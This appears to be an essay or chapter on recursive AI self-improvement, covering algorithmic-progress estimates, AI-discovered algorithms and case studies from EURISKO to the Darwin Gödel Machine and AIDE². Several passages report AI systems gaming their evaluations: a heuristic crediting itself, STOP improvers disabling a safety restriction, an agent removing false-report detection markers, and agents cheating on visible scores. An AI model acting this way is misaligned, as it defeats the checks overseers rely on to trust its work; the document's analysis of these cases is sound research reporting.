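| Epoch AI | The whole training process | 10 | 2–50 |

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some cover 95 per cent of the probability, others cover 80 per cent, and Patel and Han's covers only one standard deviation. The range for Ho and colleagues comes from a later calculation with updated data and is much wider than their original range.

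One common way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of capability and track how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. With few models to compare, this can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after a rival model, Grok 4. GPT-5 performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this is a fivefold gain in a month, which compounds to 244-million-fold in a year. Companies also keep most details of later training secret, although some of the largest recent gains have come from that stage.

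In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compare several of these estimates and interpret Gundlach and colleagues' results as efficiency gains of about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. The estimates therefore differ partly because the studies look at different models. A university group that trains small models may have seen much slower progress than a company at the frontier, even if both read the same papers. It seems safe to say that efficiency at the frontier has improved several-fold a year, but not that researchers have made discoveries every year that produce gains that large.

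### The Fourier transform and multiplication

In autumn 2026, AI improved two algorithms that many people had thought impossible to improve much. The Fourier transform converts a series of measurements, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. MRI scanners, mobile phones and audio software all depend on it. The obvious method takes about *n*² operations for *n* measurements. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log *n*. For a million measurements, that reduces a trillion operations to about 20 million. The fast Fourier transform is therefore a good example of an advance that is both large and broad.

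On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a method slightly faster than the fast Fourier transform, as part of a collection of 372 mathematical results. Cook (2026) wrote in *Faster Fourier Transform* that the older method was no longer the fastest only "in some VERY theoretical sense". OpenAI went much further on 24 November, when it proved that the Fourier transform needs about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations. The proof applies to linear circuits, in which every operation multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. It gives a method that comes as close as one likes to this rate of growth, and shows that no method's number of operations can grow more slowly.

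Maier (2026) estimated the practical saving in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. For a million measurements, log *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method could reduce the number of operations by a factor of at most four or five. The saving would be smaller if the method needs several times *n*√(log *n*) operations. With a billion measurements, the maximum rises only to about 5.5. OpenAI gave no explicit constants, and the circuit model ignores the time a computer spends moving data, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Maier expects scanners and audio software to keep using the 1965 method.

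The other algorithm multiplies very long whole numbers. The fastest methods treat the digits of each number as a series of measurements and apply a Fourier transform to each series. They multiply the two results term by term, reverse the transform and carry the digits. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method that takes about *n* log *n* steps for numbers with *n* binary digits, and most experts thought this was the best possible. OpenAI's October collection contained a method that takes about *n* × (log *n*)¹⁻ᵋ steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸².

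With a million digits, that exponent saves about one step in 2 × 10⁵⁴. To halve the number of steps, log *n* itself would have to be a number with nearly 2 × 10⁵⁴ digits, so the result makes no difference to anyone who needs to multiply two numbers. But Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the improvement "gobsmackingly enormous". Judged by growth rate alone, it is one of the largest advances in the history of multiplication, with a saving exponentially larger than any of the previous few.

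Faster matrix multiplication would matter more to AI, because training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about *n*³ operations to multiply two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the best possible exponent is 9/4. For tables with 10,000 rows, this would cut the number of operations from a trillion to a billion if the constant factors were small. In earlier methods of this kind, those factors were so large that nobody used the methods. Aaronson recalls that many theorists had expected an exponent of 2, which the proof rules out.

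Programmers have made ordinary matrix multiplication much faster without changing the exponent. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* compares a simple program with a standard library for multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows. The simple program took more than two minutes, while the library took about 40 milliseconds, making it over 3,000 times faster. Most of the gain comes from efficient code and from keeping numbers close to the processor while it needs them.

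Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *What AI math is like* (2026) that most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms have constant factors too large for them to be useful at any practical input size. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he was sure that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 papers, they would find new uses for them, some of them practical.

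### Whether rarity will last

General algorithmic advances have been rare if the term covers only widely applicable methods that save a great deal of work at practical problem sizes. The fast Fourier transform and the transformer are examples, and they came half a century apart. Even a generous list would probably contain only a few such methods per decade. Advances have been much more frequent if smaller improvements count, since these have arrived steadily in many fields. Their effects also multiply, so a threefold gain each year amounts to 27-fold after three years, whether it comes from one large advance or many small ones.

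The rarity of past algorithmic advances is a poor guide to how often AI will make discoveries that it can check by proof. By Sherry and Thompson's standard of a lower worst-case growth rate, people made about two improvements a year across 113 families of textbook problems. In October 2026 alone, AI improved the Fourier transform, whole-number multiplication, matrix multiplication and SAT. This comparison is much weaker evidence of practical progress. Sherry and Thompson checked the constants for 65 per cent of their families and found that a better growth rate had usually not brought a larger constant, but it has for most of the new algorithms.

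Advances in AI training are harder to speed up in this way, because somebody has to test them. In Gundlach and colleagues' smallest experiments, the transformer looked about eight times as efficient as the LSTM, not hundreds of times. A researcher with a small budget would have had trouble telling the transformer apart from a merely useful improvement. Some ideas do well in small tests and fail in large ones, so a clever AI would still need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale.

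Robin Hanson had suggested a similar explanation for Grace's finding that algorithms and hardware improve at comparable rates. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, he proposed that people may always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to explore most of them. If so, adding a million AI researchers would help much less than adding a million processors. He noted that this could be tested because serial processors, which do one step at a time, had almost stopped getting faster. If he was right, algorithms that can use many processors at once should keep improving while the others slow down.

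The need for experiments does not limit every kind of progress equally, though. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in response to Patel and Han that many past improvements in training text are the sort that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and keeping whichever works best. An AI could run many of these trials in parallel on small models. This could speed up improvements in training text, which may have been the largest source of recent gains in pretraining, but it would not produce a general breakthrough.

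## Why improving the improver may be harder than improving the work

The automated researchers that Greenblatt imagined would be doing meta-optimisation. They could not tell whether a selection of training text was good until they had trained a model on it. The third premise of the reply to Good is that meta-optimisation is harder than object-level work. The main reason to believe this is that each trial takes so long.

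### Three kinds of improvement

People use "self-improvement" for at least three kinds of change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates them with the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. An engineer can add a corrected grasp to the training data, which makes the robot better at its task. The engineer can also change the rule for choosing which failed grasps to correct, which improves the method if robots trained under the new rule learn more. Finally, the engineer can get better at devising such rules.

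A learner *L* has a score *J*(*L*). A learning procedure *P* turns a starting learner *L*₀ into a trained one, *P*(*L*₀), on a fixed budget. An improver *I* uses a record of failures *F* to produce a new procedure, *I*(*F*).

| What has improved | Test |
|---|---|
| Task performance | *J*(*L*′) > *J*(*L*) |
| The method | *J*(*P*′(*L*₀)) > *J*(*P*(*L*₀)) |
| The ability to find methods | Given the same new failures, *I*′(*F*) trains *L*₀ better than *I*(*F*) does |

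Object-level optimisation searches for the learner with the highest score on one task. Meta-optimisation searches for a better procedure or improver, and scores each candidate by how well the learners it produces perform across many tasks. Luo and colleagues call a system recursive only if the better improver also helps to produce its own next improvement.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, similarly reserves the term for a system that "gets better at getting better". Buying more memory doesn't count, and neither does running an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code. Yampolskiy suggests that the compiler might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second, and soon stop improving. The faster compiler still applies the same optimisations, so the programs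 it compiles run no faster than before.

A rising score does not show whether the improver has got better or only the work has. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, imagine two systems that both score zero. Any improver would add 0.1 to the first system's score and 0.8 to that of the second, which is much easier to improve. If an old improver works on the first and a new one on the second, the new one looks eight times as good, although the two improvers are equal. A fair comparison gives both improvers the same starting system and budget. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four of which had made this comparison.

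### Judging a method means running it

Szabo's 2011 essay raised this problem for genetic programming, which starts with a population of random programs, scores them, combines parts of the best ones with a few random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Genetic programming has produced useful electronic circuits because a simulator can score a circuit quickly. Szabo argued that it could not usefully evolve itself, because the only way to simulate a future run of genetic programming is to carry it out.

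The time needed rises quickly with each level. Suppose a run scores 500 programs in each of 50 generations, or 25,000 in all, and each score takes a thousandth of a second. The run takes 25 seconds. A search of the same size for a better version of genetic programming needs 25,000 such runs, which take about a week. A search for a better way of conducting that second search would take nearly 500 years. Szabo's claim that self-evolving genetic programming is useless seems too strong, since the first extra level takes only a week, but many levels of blind search would take too long to be practical.

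Randomness also makes real improvements harder to identify. Training usually starts from random settings and takes examples in a random order, so the same method gives different results each time. Chen and colleagues calculated what happens when a program tests 99 changes, none of which helps, and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. The first change has a one in two chance of setting a record, the second has one in three, and so on. If the random errors in the scores are independent, the program will accept about four useless changes on average. If the errors also follow the usual bell curve, it will report a gain of about 2.5 standard deviations, or 2.5 times the typical size of an error.

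Repeating each test reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many runs. The extra runs are a much greater burden when each takes a week rather than a second. Chen and colleagues found that, of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, only 20 had independently checked the results of two or more complete reruns.

A better learning method must also work on tasks beyond those used to select it. In a comparison of methods, a whole task counts as roughly one example, even if it contains a million photographs, so twenty tasks are a small sample. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study in which one change after another passed its tests, but the robot never managed the task the researchers wanted. In another study, a model judging its own answers accepted more and more of them, but its accuracy on a hidden test did not improve.

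Some changes help in one area but do harm in another. A sales forecaster that gives more weight to recent weeks will respond faster to a new fashion, but it may forecast Christmas sales badly. Yampolskiy notes that such trade-offs make it hard to say whether a new version of a general system is an improvement. The problem can grow over many rounds. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, warn that successive changes can interfere with one another and undo earlier gains. Catching this requires retesting old abilities as well as testing new ones, which adds work to every trial.

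### A worked example

A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the processors that do most AI training. Suppose a small training run takes 10 GPU-hours. A researcher repeats each test five times to allow for randomness, and tries the method on 20 tasks to check that it is general.

| What the researcher compares | One trial | GPU-hours per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Settings for one task | 5 training runs | 50 |
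| Training methods | 5 runs on each of 20 tasks | 1,000 |
| Ways of searching for methods | 5 searches, each through 1,000 methods | 5,000,000 |

Testing one method takes 20 times as many GPU-hours as testing a setting for a single task, and searching through 1,000 methods takes a million GPU-hours. If single runs vary by about 10 per cent, the average of 100 runs varies by about 1 per cent. The best of 1,000 useless methods would then look about 3 per cent better than the original by chance. A real improvement of 10 per cent would stand out, but one of 2 per cent could easily be missed.

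Suppose the search finds a method that cuts the compute needed for training by 10 per cent. On a run of 10 GPU-hours it saves one, so it would take a million such runs to save as much compute as the search used. For most users, the search would not be worth running. But a company about to start a single run of 50 million GPU-hours would save 5 million, five times what the search used.

The company would be betting that the gain carries over to a run five million times larger than the test runs. The bet breaks even at a 20 per cent chance of success if failure adds nothing to the cost of the large run, and at 60 per cent if failure makes that run 10 per cent more expensive.

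### How much a search can design

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that automated search is the wrong tool for inventing a learning algorithm. He proposes that it works best for programs that need little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises objects in photographs fits this description because it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture many details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer and relies on a few simple principles that people can work out for themselves.

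Byrnes also argues that automated search provides little information for designing a new algorithm. Suppose a search tries 1,000 learning algorithms from scratch and records only whether each one passes. It gets at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. That is enough to set 100 parameters with about 1,000 possible values each, if people have already designed the algorithm and know what each parameter does, but it is not much for designing an unfamiliar one. Byrnes expects each trial of a human-level algorithm to take weeks or months, at least at first, so a real search might get only dozens of bits. He accepts that automated search is useful for adjusting a design that people already understand.

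GPT-3 is a partial counterexample, as Byrnes acknowledges. It can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, using a procedure that came from ordinary training rather than from a programmer. Byrnes doubts that this is the right kind of learning for human-level AI, because the model cannot keep extending its knowledge indefinitely without more training. Even so, GPT-3 shows that an automated search can find a way of learning if it gets detailed feedback throughout a run. The information argument is much stronger against a search that gets only one score at the end.

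*DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* (2021) takes the opposite view. It compares the space of possible algorithms to Go or chess, because that space lacks most of the real world's complexity. It argues that people evolved for other things and can apply only part of their brains to such an abstract problem, so automated search might eventually replace their designs with much better ones. The comparison works well for problems like making a known calculation faster, where a computer can check the result at once. It works less well for learning methods. A Go program can tell who won from the board, but the value of a learning method depends on the data it will be used on, which reflects the complexity of the real world.

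### Proof instead of trial

If testing changes is too expensive, a machine might prove in advance that they will help. Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out a design for such a machine, as described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003). It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs.
2. Its axioms, the statements it takes as given, describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and what it knows about its surroundings.
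3. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now would achieve more of the goal than carrying on as before.
4. When it finds one, the machine switches. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

"Carrying on as before" includes continuing to search, so it covers any better change the machine might find later. If the axioms are consistent, every change the machine makes is therefore the best available by its own standard. The proof must also account for how the change will affect later changes, so the machine does not need a separate program to improve its improver, or another to improve that one.

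Schmidhuber was thinking of how long trials take. A machine could test only one way of behaving over its whole life, because the test would last that long. A proof might show in minutes how well that behaviour would work. Some proofs should be easy. For example, a small rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher will almost certainly save more time than it takes, whatever the machine's goal is.

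Most useful changes to a modern AI system are hard to justify with a proof. A proof that one network will learn English better than another would need axioms about English text, and nobody knows how to write these down in enough detail. Schmidhuber proposes handling uncertainty by adding the axioms of probability, and he points out that researchers already prove theorems about learning from uncertain data. But a general guarantee seldom shows which of two good methods will do better on a particular collection of text.

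The search for proofs is also extremely slow at the start. The machine uses a form of Levin search to test programs that write proofs, and this gives longer programs far less time. If the programming language has 50 instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, that program gets about one part in 10³⁴ of the search time. The machine could speed up its searcher after finding a useful proof, but it has to find the first one with the slow version. Yampolskiy concludes that this route to self-improvement is not feasible in practice. The method is also limited in principle. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine would have to ignore any improvement whose value was one of those truths.

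### Making the search pay

A successful search has to be done only once, but every later run can use its result. The next search therefore needs less compute. In the worked example, a 10 per cent saving reduces the next search from a million GPU-hours to 900,000. If 1,000 candidates were always enough to find another 10 per cent, an endless series of searches would use only 10 million GPU-hours in total. If the number of candidates needed grew by more than about 11 per cent each time, every search would use more GPU-hours than the one before. The fourth premise therefore depends on how quickly good ideas become scarce.

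Researchers can also use small trials to decide which large ones to run. Suppose they test all 1,000 methods at a hundredth of full size, which takes 10,000 GPU-hours. They then test the best 20 at full size, which takes another 20,000. The search takes 30,000 GPU-hours in total instead of a million.

This works only if small runs are a good guide to large ones. The transformer would have passed such a screening, though its early results barely indicated how large its lead would become. An idea that helps only at large scale would fail. As a precaution, researchers could fully test 20 of the rejected methods, chosen at random. The search would still use only 50,000 GPU-hours, a twentieth of the original total, but such a small sample could easily miss a rare method that helps only at large scale.

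An intelligent system need not search blindly, and this is the most important answer to the third premise. Byrnes expects human engineers to invent better learning algorithms by studying how earlier ones failed, forming hypotheses and running small tests. Nothing in his argument rules out an AI doing the same. If it could choose 20 promising methods instead of trying 1,000, it would need only 20,000 GPU-hours, even without small trials. Testing fewer methods would also give it fewer chances to mistake a lucky result for a real improvement.

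Past experience gives some reason for doubt. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes how one program after another learned for a while and then stopped. Many researchers came to call the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". As a program builds more complicated structures, the number of possible next steps grows, until a search that worked at first no longer does.

Hall nevertheless thought the sceptics were probably wrong. By their reasoning, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. Scientists have also improved their own methods for centuries, and a machine as capable as a person could in principle be copied to form a scientific community. Evolution took billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms, so it is weak evidence about the resources self-improvement needs. Science is a better comparison because scientists choose their experiments, but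 it has also had a growing supply of people and money. Neither example shows that a machine could keep improving itself on fixed resources.

Meta-level work also doesn't always take more time or money than object-level work. Testing a new drug, which is object-level work, can take years, while a programmer can find out in minutes whether a change to a compiler makes other programs faster. The third premise is most convincing for learning methods, because judging one usually takes many long training runs. Even there, the premise covers only the cost of each trial, not the benefits. A fix for one task may be 20 times cheaper to test than a new training method, but the method can keep saving money in every field where people train models.

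## Programs that search for better algorithms

Since the 1970s, researchers have been building programs that look for better methods. Most found something useful, but few became better at searching as they went along, which the argument for runaway self-improvement requires.

### EURISKO

Lenat's program AM, finished in 1976, started with about a hundred ideas from set theory and 243 heuristics for exploring them. It reached prime numbers and some well-known conjectures, then stopped making progress because its heuristics suited sets and it could not invent new ones for the subjects it had reached. Haase (1987) noted in *Discovery Systems* that no superhuman automated mathematicians followed.

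Lenat's next program, EURISKO, also searched for heuristics. It stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so one heuristic could modify another. Lenat and Brown admitted in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this was much harder than it had looked. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attributed the difficulty to how the program stored its heuristics. AM had kept each mathematical idea as a line or two of code. Changing "set" to "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists, which is also meaningful. But a heuristic could run to more than a page of code, and an arbitrary change to it nearly always produced nonsense. Lenat split the heuristics into dozens of small labelled parts. As the average part shrank from 60 lines to 3, the changes began to produce usable heuristics.

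EURISKO is best known for a wargame tournament in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship has about 50 adjustable features and a fleet can contain 100 ships, so nobody can try every design. The program worked in a loop:

1. Change the current fleet and simulate a battle, which takes between 2 and 30 minutes.
2. Compare the winner with the loser, and write several rules that would have favoured the winner.
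3. Check these rules against earlier battles, and fight new ones if more than one rule survives.
4. Use the surviving rules to decide which changes to try next.

Most players brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with small missiles, and it won the 1981 national tournament. EURISKO also used oddities in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 in each. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982.

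The search used 1,300 hours of computer time. Lenat went through the results about every 12 hours, removing bad rules and rewarding good ones, and claimed about 60 per cent of the credit for the win.

In this game the gains did feed back into the search. Rules from early battles guided the later battles, and one of them, that the best design is usually close to an extreme but not at it, remained useful after the organisers changed the game. EURISKO had less success with more general heuristics. In 500 hours on mathematics it considered about 1,000 new concepts and found 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to the subject. Testing a heuristic took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because it could require trying out a dozen concepts. When the program modified its own control code, it always introduced a bug.

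One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to move a small part of the code to where the program could not change it.

EURISKO eventually stopped finding new heuristics because its rules for inventing them could produce only a limited number. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, blamed its lack of knowledge, which Cyc was meant to supply. People mostly learn things close to what they already know, often by analogy, and EURISKO knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. Lenat predicted that Cyc would be learning mostly by itself from about 1994. Cyc grew to some 30 million statements but never reached that stage.

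The fourth premise predicts this pattern of good early results followed by fewer and fewer. But EURISKO is a single program, Lenat helped it along every day, and he never published its code. If Lenat was right about why EURISKO stalled, the stall is a poor guide to systems built on language models, which start with far more knowledge than it ever had. He also thought automated discovery works best in fields that people have hardly explored and where the program can run its own experiments, and most later successes fit that description.

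### Searching for network designs

Thirty-seven years after EURISKO's second win, far more computing power was available, and automating all of AI design seemed less far-fetched. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed an "AI-generating algorithm" that would search for network designs, learning algorithms and environments to learn in, so that people would no longer have to invent each component and work out how to combine dozens of them.

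Clune had two main arguments. First, like Sutton, he observed that learned solutions had replaced hand-made ones in field after field, and he expected the same to happen to the tools of machine learning. Second, the approach has already worked once, since evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced the human mind. But evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and Clune wrote that how to get the same result with much less was an open question. He thought this approach slightly more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, though he was highly uncertain.

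In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google were already using one neural network to design others. Their system trained 12,800 of the proposed networks to classify small photographs, scored each on photographs not used in training, and adjusted the proposer to favour designs like those that scored well. The search used 800 graphics processors for about four weeks, and its best design was roughly as accurate as the best human designs. Later searches did better, and by 2019 a design from one of them held the record on ImageNet.

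The searches also came to need much less computation. Researchers let all the candidate networks share one set of trained weights instead of training each from scratch, which cut a search to less than a day on a single processor.

In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar of Carnegie Mellon University tested how much the searching contributed. They used the same set of possible designs and sharing trick, but picked candidates at random. On the small photographs, the random method had an average error of 2.85 per cent, compared with errors of 2.89 and 2.76 per cent for two well-known search methods. The likely reason is that most of the performance came from the building blocks people had chosen, so almost any combination of them gave a good network.

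The designs were also fairly narrow, mostly for classifying images, and a better image classifier did not improve the next search. People designed the transformer, which appeared in 2017, when this research was most fashionable.

### VeLO

An optimiser is the formula that determines how a network's numbers change after each batch of examples. Most researchers use Adam, a short formula that two people published in 2014. A better optimiser would speed up almost all neural-network training, so it would come close to a general advance in learning methods.

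In 2022 Luke Metz and colleagues at Google released VeLO, an optimiser that is itself a small neural network. They trained it by trying slightly different versions on many different small tasks and moving towards the versions that left the trained networks with the lowest error. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, or more than 300 years on a single TPU, one of Google's AI processors.

Without any tuning, VeLO was more than four times as fast as Adam on half of 83 test tasks, even though the researchers had tuned Adam's main setting for each task. But it did badly on networks with more than about 500 million adjustable values, runs longer than about 200,000 steps and reinforcement learning, all of which lay outside the range of its training. It therefore could not help with the most expensive training runs. Another group later tested it against a wider set of well-tuned optimisers and found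 that it was not reliably faster or better, and that users still had to choose the length of the run carefully.

VeLO did not train its own successor, but some of the same researchers had tried something like that on a small scale in 2021, by having a group of randomly initialised optimisers train one another. The optimisers were almost useless at first, then improved faster and faster as the better ones took over the training. This is positive feedback, but it began from a very low level, where improvements are easy to find, and the optimisers did not surpass the methods people use.

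### DiscoRL

VeLO failed at reinforcement learning, but learned methods have since had their clearest success there. A reinforcement-learning rule determines what an agent should predict and how its network should change after each experience. The usual rules have the agent predict its total future score. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that they had used a search to find a new rule, DiscoRL.

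In their system, many agents learned to play 57 Atari games under the current version of the rule, which was itself a neural network. The rule could also have the agents predict quantities whose meaning nobody had defined in advance. The system then calculated how a small change in the rule would have affected the agents' later scores, and adjusted the rule to raise them. This detailed feedback avoids much of Byrnes's objection to searches that get only one score per run.

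The finished rule beat every hand-designed rule on the Atari games. To check whether it worked beyond Atari, Oh and colleagues also tested it on games it had never seen. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games whose levels change every time, it did better than all published methods. A second version, which learned from 103 environments, did even better on some further games. The search for the first version used about 1,000 TPU cores for less than three days, a small fraction of the compute VeLO required.

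This is probably the best example so far of a program discovering a general learning method. It also counters the strongest version of the third premise, since the search took no longer than many ordinary research projects. But the method is general only within limits. All the tests were games with a score, whereas much of the difficulty of using reinforcement learning elsewhere is deciding what to reward. People also chose the form that a rule could take, so the search could not have found a rule of any other form, however long it ran.

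The search included some feedback, because agents that learned better gave the system better evidence about how to change the rule. The procedure for changing the rule, however, stayed the same throughout. DiscoRL is a better way to train game-playing agents, but nothing about it makes it better at finding its own successor.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind had already adapted its game-playing programs to search for algorithms. The ordinary method for multiplying one two-by-two table of numbers by another takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method twice, first to two-by-two blocks and then to the numbers inside them, reduces the multiplications needed for four-by-four tables from 64 to 49.

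AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for ways to multiply tables of numbers as a one-player game. Each move adds one multiplication, and the aim is to complete the calculation in as few moves as possible. Like AlphaGo Zero, the program learned from its own play. It found a method for four-by-four tables that uses 47 multiplications, in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the best known total for multiplying a four-by-five table by a five-by-five one from 80 to 76. DeepMind also had it search for methods that ran quickly on particular chips, and it found some that were 10 to 20 per cent faster than the usual ones on large tables. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer took one of AlphaTensor's methods for five-by-five tables and removed one multiplication.

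AlphaTensor could do nothing except look for ways to multiply tables. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on any problem for which somebody can write an automatic test. It uses Google's general language model, Gemini:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that gives a score.
2. Gemini reads some earlier programs with their scores and proposes a change.
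3. The system runs the changed program and scores it.
4. Good and unusual programs go into a store, from which the system takes examples for later requests.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Mathematicians already had methods that use 46, but those work only if the order of multiplication makes no difference, so unlike the new method, they can't be applied to blocks of a larger table. For tables with 4,096 rows, nesting the new method six times takes about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than nesting Strassen's.

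AlphaEvolve's practical results were in Google's own computing. A machine in a data centre can run out of memory while its processors are partly idle, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also found a better way to divide up the large multiplications used in training Gemini. This made the calculation 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

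As with Weng's game-playing programs, each of AlphaEvolve's discoveries is narrow, but one general model produced them all. Moving from one problem to the next required a new scoring test, but the AI stayed the same.

The 1 per cent saving is part of a feedback loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and helped to train later versions of it. Google DeepMind described the gains from this loop as moderate and said each round took months. Gemini did not change during any one search.

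TTT-Discover, a January 2026 successor from researchers at Stanford University, Nvidia and elsewhere, removes that last restriction. It keeps training the language model while it works on a problem, so that the model learns from its own failed attempts. With an openly available model and a few hundred dollars of computing per problem, it improved on AlphaEvolve's best results for some mathematical problems and wrote faster programs for graphics chips. The model learns to solve only the problem it is working on, and the next problem starts again from the original model.

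### Agents that rewrite their own code

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, programmers write a scaffold, or harness, around it. This program controls the model's prompts, which tools it can use and when it tries again. Because this program is ordinary code, an agent that can write code can rewrite its own scaffold.

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) to test whether a program that improves code could improve itself. They started with a simple improver, which asks a language model for several better versions of some code and keeps the best, and gave it its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to other problems. With GPT-4 as the model, the improvers got better over several rounds and came up with well-known search strategies such as genetic algorithms. The final improver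 also beat the original on five kinds of problem that had not been used to select it. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improvers got worse from round to round.

The same loop therefore improved results with one model and worsened them with another. In Yudkowsky's uranium pile analogy, *k* depended mostly on the language model, the one component that the loop could not change. A little under half a per cent of the improvers that GPT-4 wrote switched off a safety restriction on the code they ran.

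The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues, borrows Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but doesn't require proof that each change is an improvement. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has it modify its own code, and tests the result on real programming problems. Agents that still work go into the archive, even if they score lower than their parents, because a poor agent sometimes leads to a good one. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of problems from public software projects, up from 20 per cent at the start. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

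Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions:

| Version | Problems solved at the end |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 50% |
| Every change made by the original agent | 39% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23% |

The middle row is the most useful evidence here on whether self-improvement builds on itself. When the original agent made every change, the score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11. Agents that were better at programming also seem to have been better at improving agents, but the experiment is so expensive that few people will repeat it often enough to rule out luck.

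The improvements were fairly general within programming. Among other changes, the agents gained better tools for editing files and began generating several solutions and choosing between them. The improvements also worked with a different model. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19 per cent of the problems and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent.

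It also repeated one of EURISKO's faults. In a separate test, the researchers wanted the agents to stop falsely reporting that they had run checks on their code. One agent reached a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false reports.

A fixed program still chose which agents to modify. Hyperagents, a 2026 follow-up, allows the improvement procedure itself to change and applies it to reviewing papers, robotics and olympiad mathematics as well as code, according to *Self-Evolving AI Breaks Enterprise Agent Ceiling*. SIA, another 2026 system, changes both the scaffold and the numerical weights of an open model, and gets better results than changing either alone, according to An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *SIA* (2026). Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, directs the changes from outside the loop.

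### AIDE²

Weco, a start-up, had spent two years refining AIDE, an agent for machine-learning work. Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* describes the method as a tree search. AIDE writes a program, runs it, and branches from the versions that score best. In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites AIDE. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) dates the announcement of AIDE² to 14 July 2026 and reports that, after eight days without human help, the rewritten agent beat the one Weco's experts had tuned by hand.

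Two years is about ninety times as long as eight days, but this comparison of calendar time doesn't account for how much computing each side used. For much of those two years, Weco's engineers also had weaker models than the outer agent did.

AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) reports that the outer agent made about 100 steps in the eight days, or one every two hours. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that these led to seven successive versions. The number of versions is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because a program that tried 99 useless changes and accepted each one that set a new record score would accept about four by chance. The win over the hand-tuned agent is better evidence, especially since the outer agent judged each version on a score that the inner agent could not see.

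The hidden score also reduced cheating. An agent that cheats to raise its visible score gains nothing on the hidden one, so the outer agent had no reason to keep versions that cheated. The Innermost Loop reports that the share of runs with such cheating fell from 63 to 34 per cent, though nobody had asked for this improvement. Cheating in a third of runs is still a lot for an agent whose job is to judge whether research ideas work.

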